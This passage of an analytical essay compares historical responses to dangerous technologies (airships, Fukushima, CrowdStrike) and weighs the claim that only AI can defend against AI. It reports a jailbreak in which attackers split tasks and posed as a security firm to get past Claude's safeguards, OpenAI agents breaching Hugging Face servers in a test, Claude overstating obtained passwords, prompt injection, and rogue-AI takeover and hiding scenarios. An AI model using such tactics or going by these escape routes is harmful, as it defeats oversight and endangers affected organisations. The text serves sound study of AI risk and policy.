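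They also consider a race with many rounds, in which ordinary AI products bring in money and each round has a chance p that AGI doesn't arrive. With c at 10, restraint becomes stable if careful development earns at least 6 × (1 − p)/p more per round than racing ahead alone. That margin is 0.67 when p is 0.9 and 6 when p is 0.5. Restraint is easier to sustain while AGI seems far away, so a government that waited to negotiate until AGI looked close would find an agreement harder to sustain.

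### The United States and China

The US and Chinese governments have both said publicly that they want to advance AI quickly. Abraham and colleagues cite the White House's July 2025 AI plan, *Winning the Race*, and China's March 2025 promise to increase support for AI. The race accelerated just as researchers were warning of catastrophe, and Tan, in the May 2026 version of his paper, takes this as a sign that his model is right. This is weak evidence, because governments that disbelieved the warnings or wanted the economic gains would have behaved the same way.

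Abraham and colleagues point to evidence that the United States concentrates on building the most capable models, while China may put more weight on spreading AI through its economy. If the country that comes second can still benefit greatly from using AI, Tan's assumption that the loser gets almost nothing would be wrong, B would be larger, and there would be less to gain from hurrying. In the example above, raising B from 20 to 60 cuts the gain from accelerating alone from 16 to 8, and a cost of 10 is enough to make restraint stable.

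*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the rivalry between the United States and China as a series of interactions. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr worries about the moment when one country thinks the other is close to AI far beyond human ability. He proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

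Monitoring could help for most of the race and then make its end more dangerous. Tan reasons that if each side could inspect the other's computing hardware and see that AGI was years away, it could put safety first. But a country that saw its rival about to succeed might rush out an unsafe system of its own. He would therefore combine monitoring with a treaty that gives the loser part of the prize. With I = 10, π = 0.6 and D = 50, the loser's share would have to be 40% to keep both rivals from deploying earlier than would be best for the two together. A government that expected to win would find that a lot to promise, and one that expected to lose would have to trust the winner to hand over its share.

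## When users leave and when they stay: nuclear power, airships and a failed software update

People who give up a dangerous machine usually hand no advantage to an enemy, unlike a government that gives up a weapon. They lose what the machine did for them, which they can often get elsewhere. Passenger airships and nuclear power are the best-known technologies that people abandoned after a disaster, though both were already in decline and Japan has since partly returned to nuclear power. CrowdStrike kept nearly all its customers after its faulty software update in July 2024.

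### Airships after the Hindenburg

On 6 May 1937 the German airship Hindenburg caught fire while landing at Lakehurst, New Jersey. Thirty-five of the 97 people on board died, as did a man on the ground, and cinemas around the world showed film of the fire. Within weeks the company that ran it withdrew its other passenger airship, the Graf Zeppelin, which had carried more than 13,000 passengers in nine years without a passenger death. Nobody has run a regular airship service across an ocean since.

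Both ships floated on hydrogen, which burns. Helium doesn't burn, but the United States produced nearly all of it and restricted exports. Congress loosened the restriction after the fire, but in 1938, after Germany annexed Austria, the US interior secretary refused to release any. The next German airship therefore flew on hydrogen too. It never entered passenger service, and Germany scrapped it in 1940. Some of the collapse therefore came from a supplier's restriction rather than from passengers avoiding airships, and a count of lost passengers can't separate the two.

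Airships were also in decline before the Hindenburg fire. Britain gave them up after the R101 crash killed 48 people in 1930, and the US Navy lost one large helium airship in 1933 and another in 1935. Aeroplanes were catching up, and Pan American began carrying passengers by flying boat across the Pacific in October 1936 and across the Atlantic in June 1939, at more than twice the Hindenburg's speed. The Hindenburg's last flight carried 61 crew, some of them trainees, for 36 passengers. If it had landed safely, airships might have flown the Atlantic for a few more seasons, but the war would have stopped them in 1939, and they would then have faced much better aeroplanes. The fire probably hastened the likely end of passenger airships. The US Navy, which had helium, went on flying smaller airships until 1962.

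### Nuclear power after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan and cut the power that cooled its reactors. Three reactor cores melted, and about 150,000 people left their homes. Japan had 54 reactors, which supplied nearly 30% of its electricity. Most of those outside the disaster area kept running until their next routine inspection, after which the authorities did not let them restart. By May 2012 all of them had stopped. Two later restarted and ran for about a year, but none ran from September 2013 to August 2015.

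Household customers had almost no part in this decision, which belonged to the national government, a new regulator with stricter standards, the courts and local governors. Households could not refuse nuclear electricity while the reactors ran or buy it after the reactors stopped.

The effect on world output was large and came from two countries. The table gives rounded generation in terawatt-hours (billions of kilowatt-hours).

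| | 2010 | 2012 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 280 | 17 | −263 |
| Germany | 133 | 94 | −39 |
| All other countries | 2,217 | 2,235 | +18 |
| World | 2,630 | 2,346 | −284 |

Fukushima played a smaller part in Germany's exit from nuclear power than it seems to have. Under a 2002 law, the last reactors would have closed in about 2022. In late 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years, but it reversed this a few months later, after the accident. It permanently closed eight of the 17 reactors and set a deadline of the end of 2022 for the rest. The last three closed in April 2023, after a short delay during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The accident therefore led the government to cancel an extension that was less than a year old and to close some old reactors sooner. Without Fukushima, the extension might have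 stood, or a later government might have repealed it.

Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity had also been falling for years before the Fukushima accident. It fell from a peak of about 17.5% in 1996 to about 13% in 2010 and about 9% in 2024, so roughly half the fall came before the accident. The share fell mainly because demand for electricity grew while few countries built reactors. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered in the five years before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, as costs rose and growth in demand slowed. The accident, which people often blame for ending American construction, made matters worse but was not the only cause.

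Total nuclear output has recovered to a record of about 2,667 terawatt-hours in 2024, just above the previous record of 2,660 in 2006. China contributed most to the recovery. It stopped approving new reactors after Fukushima, started again in 2012, and by 2024 was generating more than five times as much nuclear electricity as in 2010.

Japan has returned to nuclear power slowly. Imported fuel became very expensive in 2022, and the government began pressing for more reactor restarts. Fourteen reactors had restarted by the end of 2024, but nuclear power supplied less than a tenth of Japan's electricity that year, about a third of its share before the accident. The government's 2025 energy plan dropped the aim of relying on nuclear power as little as possible and set a target of about 20% of electricity by 2040. In January 2026 Tepco, the company that ran Fukushima Daiichi, restarted one of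 its reactors for the first time since the accident.

Doing without reactors was harder for Japan than for Germany, which helps explain why Japan returned to nuclear power and Germany didn't. Japan imports almost all its fuel and has no power lines to other countries. Germany had its own coal, a large wind and solar programme and neighbours to trade electricity with. Japan also still had many usable reactors, and restarting one cost far less than building a new plant. German operators had begun taking theirs apart.

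### CrowdStrike after July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors computers for signs of attack. To do this it runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the whole machine. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a file describing new attack methods. The file required Falcon to check 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20, so Falcon tried to read memory outside the permitted range and Windows crashed. Many computers crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed, under 1% of those running Windows, but they included machines at airlines, hospitals and banks. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest American companies at about $5.4 billion.

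Annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of active subscriptions, is the best measure of whether customers stayed. The figures below come from the company's quarterly results.

| Quarter ending | Recurring revenue | Growth over a year | Added in the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | $3.86 billion | 32% | $218 million |
| October 2024 | $4.02 billion | 27% | $153 million |
| July 2025 | $4.66 billion | 20% | $221 million |
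| October 2025 | $4.92 billion | 23% | $265 million |
| January 2026 | $5.25 billion | 24% | $331 million |
| July 2026 | $5.84 billion | 25% | $333 million |
| October 2026 | $6.26 billion | 27% | $419 million |

The outage slowed CrowdStrike's growth for about a year. The company added roughly $800 million of recurring revenue in the 12 months after July 2024, compared with about $930 million in the 12 months before. Its growth rate fell to 20%, but the outage didn't cause all of that drop, because growth had already been slowing as the company got bigger. Additions then picked up, and in the latest quarter they were 58% higher than in the same quarter of 2025, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026). Total revenue in that quarter was $1.58 billion, up 28%, according to RTTNews' *CrowdStrike Turns To Profit In Q3, Lifts FY27 View,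 To Buy Zscaler* (2026). The growth in 2026 doesn't show that customers had forgiven CrowdStrike, since George Kurtz, the chief executive, credited some of it to companies' worry about the security of AI, which should have helped competitors too.

Few customers left CrowdStrike after the outage. In its *CRWD Q3 2025 Earnings Call*, held in November 2024, executives reported gross retention of over 97%, less than half a percentage point lower than the quarter before. This rate is the share of the previous year's subscriptions, by value, that belongs to customers who have stayed, so it doesn't fall when a customer only reduces its subscription. Net retention, which also counts cuts and increases, was 115%, meaning that existing customers as a group were spending more than a year earlier. The finance chief, Burt Podbere, nevertheless said that the outage had led to more cuts and fewer extra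 purchases. The company has an interest in a cheerful account, but its retention rates deserve more trust than its executives' descriptions of customers' feelings, because it can face legal penalties for misleading investors about the rates.

### Contracts and discounts

Many customers could not have left at once, because subscriptions typically run for one to three years, according to Market Inference (2026), a summary of the company's annual report. If all subscriptions ran for three years and ended evenly over time, about 8% of their value would have come up for renewal in the first full quarter after the outage. Losing an extra half a point of total subscription value would then mean that an extra 6% of the customers free to leave had left. With two-year contracts the figure is 4%, and with one-year contracts 2%. The true figures could be somewhat higher, because Podbere said more contracts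 come up for renewal in the quarter ending in January. But gross retention was still 97% in that quarter, and CrowdStrike (2025) reported the same for the next one. By October 2026 all one-year and two-year contracts from before the outage had run out, as had about three-quarters of any three-year contracts. CrowdStrike (2026) reported in August that both retention rates had risen, without giving the percentages. Old contracts delayed departures, but they can't explain much of the retention two years later.

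Discounts are harder to assess. CrowdStrike offered affected customers what it called customer commitment packages until January 2025. Podbere estimated that they reduced the recurring revenue added in the October 2024 quarter by about $25 million, and he expected a further reduction of about $30 million in the next quarter. Together these reductions equal about 1.3% of recurring revenue. *Story Stocks*, a market commentary from June 2025, puts the later cost at $10 million to $15 million a quarter, about 1% of revenue. The packages could have been worth much more to customers than they cost CrowdStrike, since an extra software product costs its maker little to supply.

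CrowdStrike's published results do not show how many customers the discounts persuaded to stay, but a rough upper limit is possible. The company delivered most packages through Falcon Flex, a type of contract that lets customers draw on any of its products. Customers signed Flex deals worth more than $600 million in the October 2024 quarter and more than $1 billion in the next. If every one of those customers would otherwise have left, and the deals ran for two or three years, the discounts preserved roughly 13% to 19% of the company's recurring revenue. The real share must be far smaller, because the deals included new customers and others who wanted more products anyway, although packages delivered in other ways would add something.

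The discounts also increased customers' reliance on CrowdStrike. In the October 2024 quarter, most of the value of its compensation packages came from extra products rather than extra time. One large travel company affected by the outage went from eight products to 14 and increased its spending by more than $15 million. The share of customers using at least eight products rose from 20% that October to 26% in July 2026. Flex accounts now make up $2.8 billion of recurring revenue, or about 45%, according to finanzen.at's *CrowdStrike* (2026). Flex had existed for nearly a year before the outage, so some of this growth would have happened anyway.

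Kurtz said that if customers were leaving, it would be the very small ones that buy security through an outside IT firm, because they can easily switch suppliers. A large company would have to replace the software on thousands of machines and retrain the people who run it while attackers kept trying to get in. It would also gain little, because a rival's program would probably need similar access to Windows and could fail the same way. Even a customer who left CrowdStrike would probably have kept using security software.

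### Five questions about twelve cases

Five questions help compare the cases so far. Does the technology protect against the harm it did? How difficult or expensive is it to switch? Do people blame the technology, or a person, vendor or enemy? Do buyers or a regulator decide whether its use continues? Does a rival gain if one side doesn't use it? The table omits online shopping and remote work because digital services did no harm in the pandemic.

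| Case | Protects against its own harm? | Cost of switching | Blame | Who decided | Does a rival gain? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT scanners, US | Partly, in newer models | Low for some scans | Staff and scanners | Hospitals | Hardly | Fewer risky scans, faster replacement |
| Software after cyberattacks | Yes | High | Attackers | Companies | Yes | Modest rise in protection |
| Guns after mass shootings | Buyers think so | Low | Gunmen | Buyers | Buyers think so | Short surge in sales |
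| CrowdStrike | No | High for large customers | Vendor | Companies | Yes, attackers | Nearly all stayed |
| Biodefence laboratories | Yes | Moderate | One person | Government | Possibly | More laboratories, stricter rules |
| Gain-of-function research | Supporters think so | Low | Disputed | Governments | Possibly | Partial US restriction |
| New Orleans levees | Yes | Very high | Storm and engineers | Government | No | Stronger levees |
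| Insecticides, Cañete | For a few seasons | Moderate | The products | Growers and government | No | Abandoned |
| Hydrogen bomb | Yes, by deterrence | Low | Enemy | Government | Yes | Built |
| Nuclear power, Japan | No | High | Technology, owner and regulator | Government and regulator | No | Shut down, partly restored |
| Nuclear power, Germany | No | Moderate | Technology | Government | No | Abandoned |
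| Passenger airships | No | Low | Hydrogen airships | Operator and governments | No | Abandoned |

The cases divide most neatly by what people blamed. People gave up the insecticides, airships and reactors that they blamed, at least for a time, and kept or expanded technologies when they mainly blamed someone or something else. But what people blamed may reflect their decision more than it explains it. After the same accident at Fukushima, the German government concluded that nuclear power was too dangerous, while the British and Chinese governments treated the accident as a problem of one site and an old design and went on planning reactors.

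It is more useful to ask whether the technology protects against its own harm, since an observer can often answer that before anyone decides what to do. This test fits 10 of the 12 cases if the CT scanners count as a yes and the insecticides as a no. Asking whether a rival would gain fits about nine, largely because the two questions overlap, as a weapon or a security program protects its owner against someone who has not given up theirs.

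The cost of switching matters most when the technology offers no protection against its own harm. Large customers stayed with CrowdStrike because leaving was expensive. Japan gave up nuclear power despite the expense, and then partly returned to it. Airship passengers could switch to ocean liners and, soon, aeroplanes. When the technology does offer protection, the cost of switching is a poor guide to whether users stay, since gun buyers and the American government in 1950 could both have gone without it at little expense.

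Who decides seems to affect how far the response goes more than its direction. Governments closed reactors, but they also built laboratories, levees and bombs. Buyers' choices alone did not eliminate any technology in the table, and even the Cañete growers asked the government for a ban.

Several cases in the table fit the pattern badly. CrowdStrike's software protects customers from attackers but not from its own faults, and they kept it anyway. Supporters of gain-of-function research say it offers protection, yet the United States restricted it. The hydrogen bomb had harmed nobody when Truman decided to pursue it, so it belongs in the table only as a response to the atomic bomb, a weaker nuclear weapon. The CT row combines two opposite responses.

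### How little twelve cases can prove

If the yes or no answers to the five questions were decided by a coin toss for every case, there would be an 18% chance that at least one question matched the results, in one direction or the other, in ten or more of the 12 cases. The chance of at least one matching in eight or more would be 91%. The question about protection would have matched only eight if the CT scanners and the insecticides had gone the other way.

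Even those odds make the table look stronger than it is, because they assume that someone wrote and answered the questions before learning what happened. Here the results were already known, and many of the answers are a matter of judgment. Calling the cost of leaving nuclear power "moderate" for Germany and "high" for Japan is reasonable, but it is easier when one knows that Japan went back to it.

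The cases are not a representative sample of crises. Eight of the 12 are mainly American, and nearly all began with an event that made headlines. They leave out slow harms, such as those from asbestos and leaded petrol, which governments restricted over decades. They also leave out the many small accidents after which nobody changed anything, which may well be the most common kind of crisis.

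## The argument that only AI can defend against AI

In most of the twelve cases, people kept or expanded a technology that protected them against its own kind of harm and gave up one that didn't. Many AI developers and officials say that AI offers such protection. They argue that if criminals or a rogue AI attack with AI, only AI will be able to stop them. The argument has good support in computer security and much less in biology. Even where it holds, it shows only that defenders should use AI, and further argument is needed to show that developers should build more capable AI.

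### Who has made the argument

Elon Musk and Sam Altman used an early version of this argument in December 2015, when they helped to found OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory that would make its AI available to everyone. The journalist Steven Levy asked them whether this would help a "Dr. Evil". *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015) quoted and criticized their answers. Altman said that just as good people collectively restrain bad ones, he expected that "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors". He was more afraid of a single, vastly more powerful AI with nothing to oppose it. Musk and Altman had discussed the same comparison over dinner, according to Greenspun's *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (2023). OpenAI's founding statement, quoted in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), called for distributing AI only as widely as was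 safe.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, extended the argument to AGI in 2023. He wrote on Twitter that if a malicious person could build a harmful AGI, larger and better-funded groups could build systems that specialize in defeating it, as a kind of police force.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, is much more worried about AI but also wants defensive systems. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), an essay in the Journal of Democracy, he proposed a network of publicly funded non-profit laboratories, under international oversight, that would research AI safety and prepare defences against rogue AI. He wanted these laboratories in addition to regulation. He later wrote in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that a majority of good AIs might not defeat a minority of rogue ones, although people should certainly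 try to find countermeasures.

In *To defend against malicious AI* (2025), Ali Nouri, a former US government official, compares defensive AI to "a digital immune system". He wants models that learn what normal activity looks like on a power grid or in a laboratory, flag anything unusual and contain it before people notice. Banks already use such models to catch fraudulent payments within milliseconds. Nouri wants public funding for models built for defence, and complains that AI companies spend most of their money on making general-purpose models more capable.

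In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese government had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations and had broken into a few. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the work into innocent-looking tasks and posing as a security firm testing its clients' defences. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic gave too little technical detail for others to check its account.

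Anthropic then argued that it should continue to develop and release such models because the abilities that made Claude useful to the attackers also make it crucial for defence. It added that its own investigators had relied heavily on Claude to analyse the attack. Anthropic sells Claude, so it had a commercial interest in this argument.

### What the argument assumes

The argument that defenders need AI depends on five premises:

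1. Nobody can prevent all hostile AI, whether a criminal directs it or it acts on its own.
2. Hostile AI works at a speed and scale that people cannot match.
3. AI of similar ability can match it.
4. Defenders can trust that AI.
5. Defenders will have it in place in time.

Together these support wider use of AI. To justify greater capability, a developer also needs to claim that attackers would get stronger AI even if the more careful developers stopped, or that each new generation of AI helps defenders more than attackers. Anthropic makes the argument up to this point in its answer but does not defend either claim.

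### Preventing hostile AI, and keeping up with it

Nouri gives good reasons to doubt that governments can prevent all hostile AI. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies have built competitive systems by linking many weaker chips. Anyone can adapt open-weight models, and developers' safeguards sometimes fail, as Anthropic's did.

However, limits that fail to stop every attacker may still make hostile AI weaker and rarer. Bengio points out that only a few companies supply the most advanced chips, and that the rising cost of training will probably leave few organizations able to build the strongest systems. Limits should therefore work better against frontier AI than against models people have already downloaded, but they offer less protection against a rogue AI from a leading developer. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers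 of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test.

The speed and scale of hostile AI are easier to establish. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites an earlier finding that people took about three weeks on average to turn a software flaw into a working attack. The need for this skilled labour used to limit the number of attacks, and AI can now supply some of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI has contributed to faster and larger attacks, but its effect on their frequency is unknown. So far AI has mostly sped up existing methods rather than created new ones.

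Security experts have long relied on placing several imperfect barriers in an attacker's way, but more attempts can defeat this strategy. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warned of this after the espionage campaign, according to CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025). In an invented example, a company has five independent barriers that each stop 80% of attempts. A single attempt has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of getting through all five. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 0.3% with ten attempts, 27% with 1,000 and 96% with 10,000. An attacker that can resume from the last barrier it passed needs only about 25 attempts on average.

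Defenders don't always need to match this speed. An attack that takes a millisecond still fails if engineers have already repaired the flaw it exploits, and it can't reach a machine over the internet if that machine isn't connected. Speed matters most when the defender has to find and shut out an attacker already inside the network.

### Attack against repair

The offence–defence balance describes how much defenders must spend to cancel what attackers gain from a given amount of spending. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that computer security favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and considered how AI might change each. Attackers can choose their target and timing and need only one success, while defenders can design and monitor their own networks. Lohn concludes that AI will help both sides in different ways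 and that no single answer is possible. Measuring the balance in money is also difficult, because estimates of what an offensive operation costs vary by a factor of a million.

*Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that AI has traditionally helped defenders but warns that the newest models could favour attackers. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a paper on the European Union's security rules for digital products, reports on 23 contests in which AI agents attacked and defended computer systems. The defenders patched 54% of the flaws, while the attackers gained entry in 28% of cases. When the defenders also had to keep services running and stop every intrusion, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The paper calls this an equilibrium, but 23 contests are too few to show that the two sides were equal.

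In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on flaws with no published solutions, so the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training. The agents had to exploit or repair software in five environments, and the researchers' programs scored them from 0 to 1. The agents scored higher on repair in two environments and on attack in three. The table shows six of the seven systems.

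| System | Attack score | Repair score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.04 | 0.22 |

The scores for attack and repair use different criteria, so 0.60 for attack and 0.22 for repair doesn't mean that attacking was almost three times as easy. The researchers also chose software they knew well rather than a random sample. However, the open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored nearly as well on attack as Claude Opus 5, and developers can't withdraw models that people have downloaded. In a separate set of cryptographic tasks, repair scored higher than attack in both environments.

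Repairs that look successful can also fail later. In 92 of 524 tests (18%), another attack got through after the defender had stopped the original one. The tests were not independent, so the figure is a rough guide. These results support the premise that AI of similar ability can match hostile AI only for some kinds of flaw.

### Trusting the defender

Alexander's main objection to OpenAI's founders was that they assumed people could control the AI they were handing out. If very capable AI doesn't reliably do what its owner wants, giving it to many good people creates many possible failures. Bengio similarly argues that an owner's goodwill does not guarantee that their AGI will behave well.

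Today's systems raise a more ordinary problem of trust, which is false alarms. Suppose, using invented figures, that a hospital's network handles a million events a day, ten of them hostile. A defensive AI catches 99% of the hostile events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would stop about ten attacks a day and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Checking each alarm for ten minutes would take staff about 170 hours a day and slow the defence to human speed. If the AI acted alone, it would interrupt about 1,000 pieces of legitimate work a day. An attacker can tolerate far more mistakes, because a failed attempt usually does it little harm.

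Attackers can also turn defensive AI against its owner by hiding instructions in the text it reads (prompt injection). *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes research on attackers who add new flaws to software while appearing to repair it. The attack cost about a thousandth as much as the defence, and automated defences caught only about 62% of cases. Like CrowdStrike's software, defensive AI needs wide access to the systems it protects, so its failures could be just as disruptive.

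Giving a defender less freedom is one way to make it easier to trust. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict events but have no goals of its own and take no actions. It could estimate whether another AI's proposed action was dangerous, and people could block the action if the risk was too high. This would work better for supervising AI that people already control than for defending against an attacker's AI, which wouldn't submit its plans for review.

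### Having the defence in place in time

Large organizations will probably have defensive AI first. Their networks produce more data for it to learn from, according to an analysis in Lawfare, so AI should have the least effect on conflicts between states and well-funded targets. A small water company may have old equipment and no security staff. Breach disclosure laws got Californian companies to run server software that was only about ten days newer, which suggests that many organizations are slow to update even when updates are free. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that defenders lack standard ways to check the quality of AI tools, which makes the tools hard to adopt where reliability is essential. Nouri therefore asks for tested tools and public support that small utilities, schools and local governments can use.

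Defence is much harder in biology, because people have to manufacture and deliver it. Bengio uses biological weapons as his main example of why good AIs might lose. A rogue AI could prepare a pathogen in secret and release it everywhere at once, while defenders struggled to find a cure. Unlike human attackers, it would have no reason to fear catching the disease.

Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. US regulators authorized the vaccine in December, after large trials, and factories needed many more months to supply the world. If infections double every week, there are about 18% fewer infections when a vaccine arrives two days sooner, and 94% fewer when it arrives four weeks sooner. Faster design would have helped much less than faster trials and production. AI might help with those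 too, and it could matter more for diseases such as HIV, for which nobody has a working vaccine design.

Some biological defences don't depend on matching the attacker's intelligence. Masks and air filters work against many airborne microbes, including unknown ones, if people have stockpiled enough equipment beforehand. Nouri suggests having AI check every order for custom DNA against known pathogens, which could stop an attack before anyone makes the microbe. This is a good use of AI, but its value depends on every supplier running the checks.

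### Could good AI stop an AI that is out of control?

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes argues that well-behaved AGIs would fail to stop out-of-control ones in many scenarios, because attack can be easier than defence and because their owners might not trust them with enough resources or freedom to win. He doubts that better computer security or international coordination would solve this. The measures he thinks might work are drastic, such as forcibly preventing everyone from building AGI or using friendly AGIs that people could no longer correct, and he thinks it unlikely that anyone will carry them out well.

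*The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, had been more optimistic. It assumed that people with well-behaved AI and similar resources could copy any plan a harmful AI could use to gain influence. If they started with most of the world's money and computers, they should then keep most of the influence. Christiano also listed ways the assumption could fail. It works best for contests over money or computing power, but copying a plan to release a pathogen, for example, would protect nobody.

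Another reply is that the first rogue AIs may be weak. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that an AI that expects its developer to replace it soon might attempt a takeover with little chance of success, because waiting would leave it with none. It might also overestimate its chances. Defenders could then beat these early attackers and learn from the experience. This reply depends on AI improving gradually. Alexander accepted in 2015 that OpenAI's plan made most sense if many systems improved slowly and at about the same pace. If one system pulled far ahead within weeks, neither the number of good AIs nor the lessons of earlier attacks would help much.

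### Last-resort responses to a rogue AI

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), RAND researcher Michael Vermeer studied what the United States could do alone and at short notice if a rogue AI had spread around the world and threatened catastrophe. He considered three kinds of response, the third of which includes two AI tools.

| Response | Aim | Main difficulty | Verdict |
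|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space | Damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse | Uncertain effect, huge damage to society, risk of nuclear war | Highly unattractive except in the most extreme circumstances |
| Shutting down the internet | Stop the AI from spreading and coordinating | Too many alternative routes, and it would contain the AI without removing it | Unlikely to be fully effective |
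| Self-copying programs | Use up the computing power the AI needs | The AI might wipe them out | Speculative |
| Hunter AI | Find the AI and delete it | It may need so much freedom that people lose control of it | Speculative |

Vermeer thinks the two AI tools are relatively more likely to work. A hunter AI might have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power from scattered machines. That advantage might make up for the limits people placed on the hunter. But he suspects that a system strong enough to win may be one that people can't control, in which case the hunter could become a second rogue AI.

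He also suggests using the responses in layers, starting with AI tools, then shutting down the internet to limit further spread, and using nuclear explosions only if everything else has failed. The order matters because a shutdown could cut the hunter AI off from its target, and an electromagnetic pulse could destroy the computers it runs on. He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide, so governments should plan together in advance and put great weight on prevention.

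### Whether defenders need stronger AI

Heldt and colleagues also tested three systems on 209 flaws that were already public, and the results give a rough indication of whether newer models help defenders. GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 161 of the flaws and repaired 175. The later GPT-5.5, running in the same software, exploited 201 and repaired 178, an increase of 40 successful attacks but only three repairs.

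Suppose the defender tries to repair each flaw before the attacker tries to exploit it, and that success at one is unrelated to success at the other. The chance that the repair fails and the attack succeeds is then:

| | Defender uses GPT-5.3-Codex | Defender uses GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker uses GPT-5.3-Codex | 12.5% | 11.4% |
| Attacker uses GPT-5.5 | 15.6% | 14.3% |

Whichever model the attacker uses, the defender does slightly better with the newer one, so each defender has a reason to upgrade. But when both sides upgrade, the risk rises from 12.5% to 14.3%. The difference of three repairs could be due to chance, and the result might not hold for other pairs of models. Still, the table shows how defenders can need the latest AI and still be worse off because it was released.

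Defenders benefit most from having a better model than attackers have. OpenAI, for example, runs a programme called Daybreak that gives selected users more access to its models' security abilities. Such early access would give defenders time to repair flaws. The advantage would last only until attackers gained similar abilities by stealing the model, tricking it into helping them or downloading a rival's.

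Defenders may not always need frontier AI. *Certifying Ghosts* reports that a smaller model, which a company could run on its own computers, matched a frontier model's results in defence and detected the attacker ten times faster in one complex test. Yet the paper also calls the attackers' capability "the only thing quick enough" for defence. Both claims can be true if AI's speed matters more than its peak ability, but then the paper's evidence supports wider use of AI more than greater capability. Nouri's proposal is consistent with this, because he wants specialized models rather than stronger general ones.

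Finding unknown flaws before attackers do is a better reason to want more capable AI. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that current defensive tools struggle to predict how attacks will happen, so defenders should develop attacking AI and learn from it. If a new model can find flaws that older ones miss, defenders will want to run it on their own software first. The same model would be valuable to a thief and dangerous if it escaped control.

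The other possible justification, that attackers would get stronger AI anyway, does not fit the espionage campaign well. The attackers used Claude, which Anthropic had built and released. Without Claude, they might have used a rival's model, but it would probably have worked less well for them, since they chose Claude. Developers would have to trust one another to stop together, and a developer that thinks itself the safest has an extra reason to build stronger AI first, as in Tan's saviour premium.

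### Other ways to reduce the danger

Some defences make an attack harder however capable the attacker is. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, recommends relying on physical and mathematical limits that even a superhuman AI could not get around. Examples include emergency switches at power stations that only a person on site can operate, and machines that refuse commands without a cryptographic key. He also recommends automatic circuit breakers that halt AI systems when they interact in dangerous ways, much as stock exchanges halt trading. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that such defences would also work against a person who controlled a very capable AI.

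Isolation has drawbacks. A hospital that disconnects its records from the internet can't easily share them with other hospitals. An isolated system also needs people to bring in updates, and an attacker can try to persuade or bribe them. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained AI might leave dormant copies of itself on many devices, in which case cutting its connections would not fully remove it. He therefore includes AI countermeasures among the early responses to a hostile system, alongside closer monitoring and isolation.

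Repairing flaws is the alternative that benefits most from existing AI. Defenders who find a flaw and install the repair before an attacker uses it don't have to compete at machine speed. Heldt and colleagues found that in three of the five private environments they studied, AI agents' repair scores rose when the agents received hints about where in the program to look. Software companies often have such information and can supply it without waiting for a stronger model.

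Older models suit much of this routine work. Months of use have exposed many of their faults, and an organization can test one thoroughly before giving it authority over a network. But attackers have also had that time to study these models, so a defender that never changed its model would become predictable. Using several older models for monitoring and putting a person in charge of the most disruptive actions would limit the damage from a fault in any one model.

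Limits on who may build the strongest systems would directly reduce the number of dangerous ones. They would also concentrate power in a few organizations, which OpenAI's founders wanted to avoid. Bengio would therefore require those organizations to accept outside oversight and give the public a say in how they use their systems. He favours giving trusted researchers controlled access to such models instead of releasing them for anyone to download. If a licensed developer lost control of its AI, these limits would not stop that AI from attacking, but other attackers would have fewer models of similar strength.

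## How buyers, developers and governments responded to the Hugging Face attack

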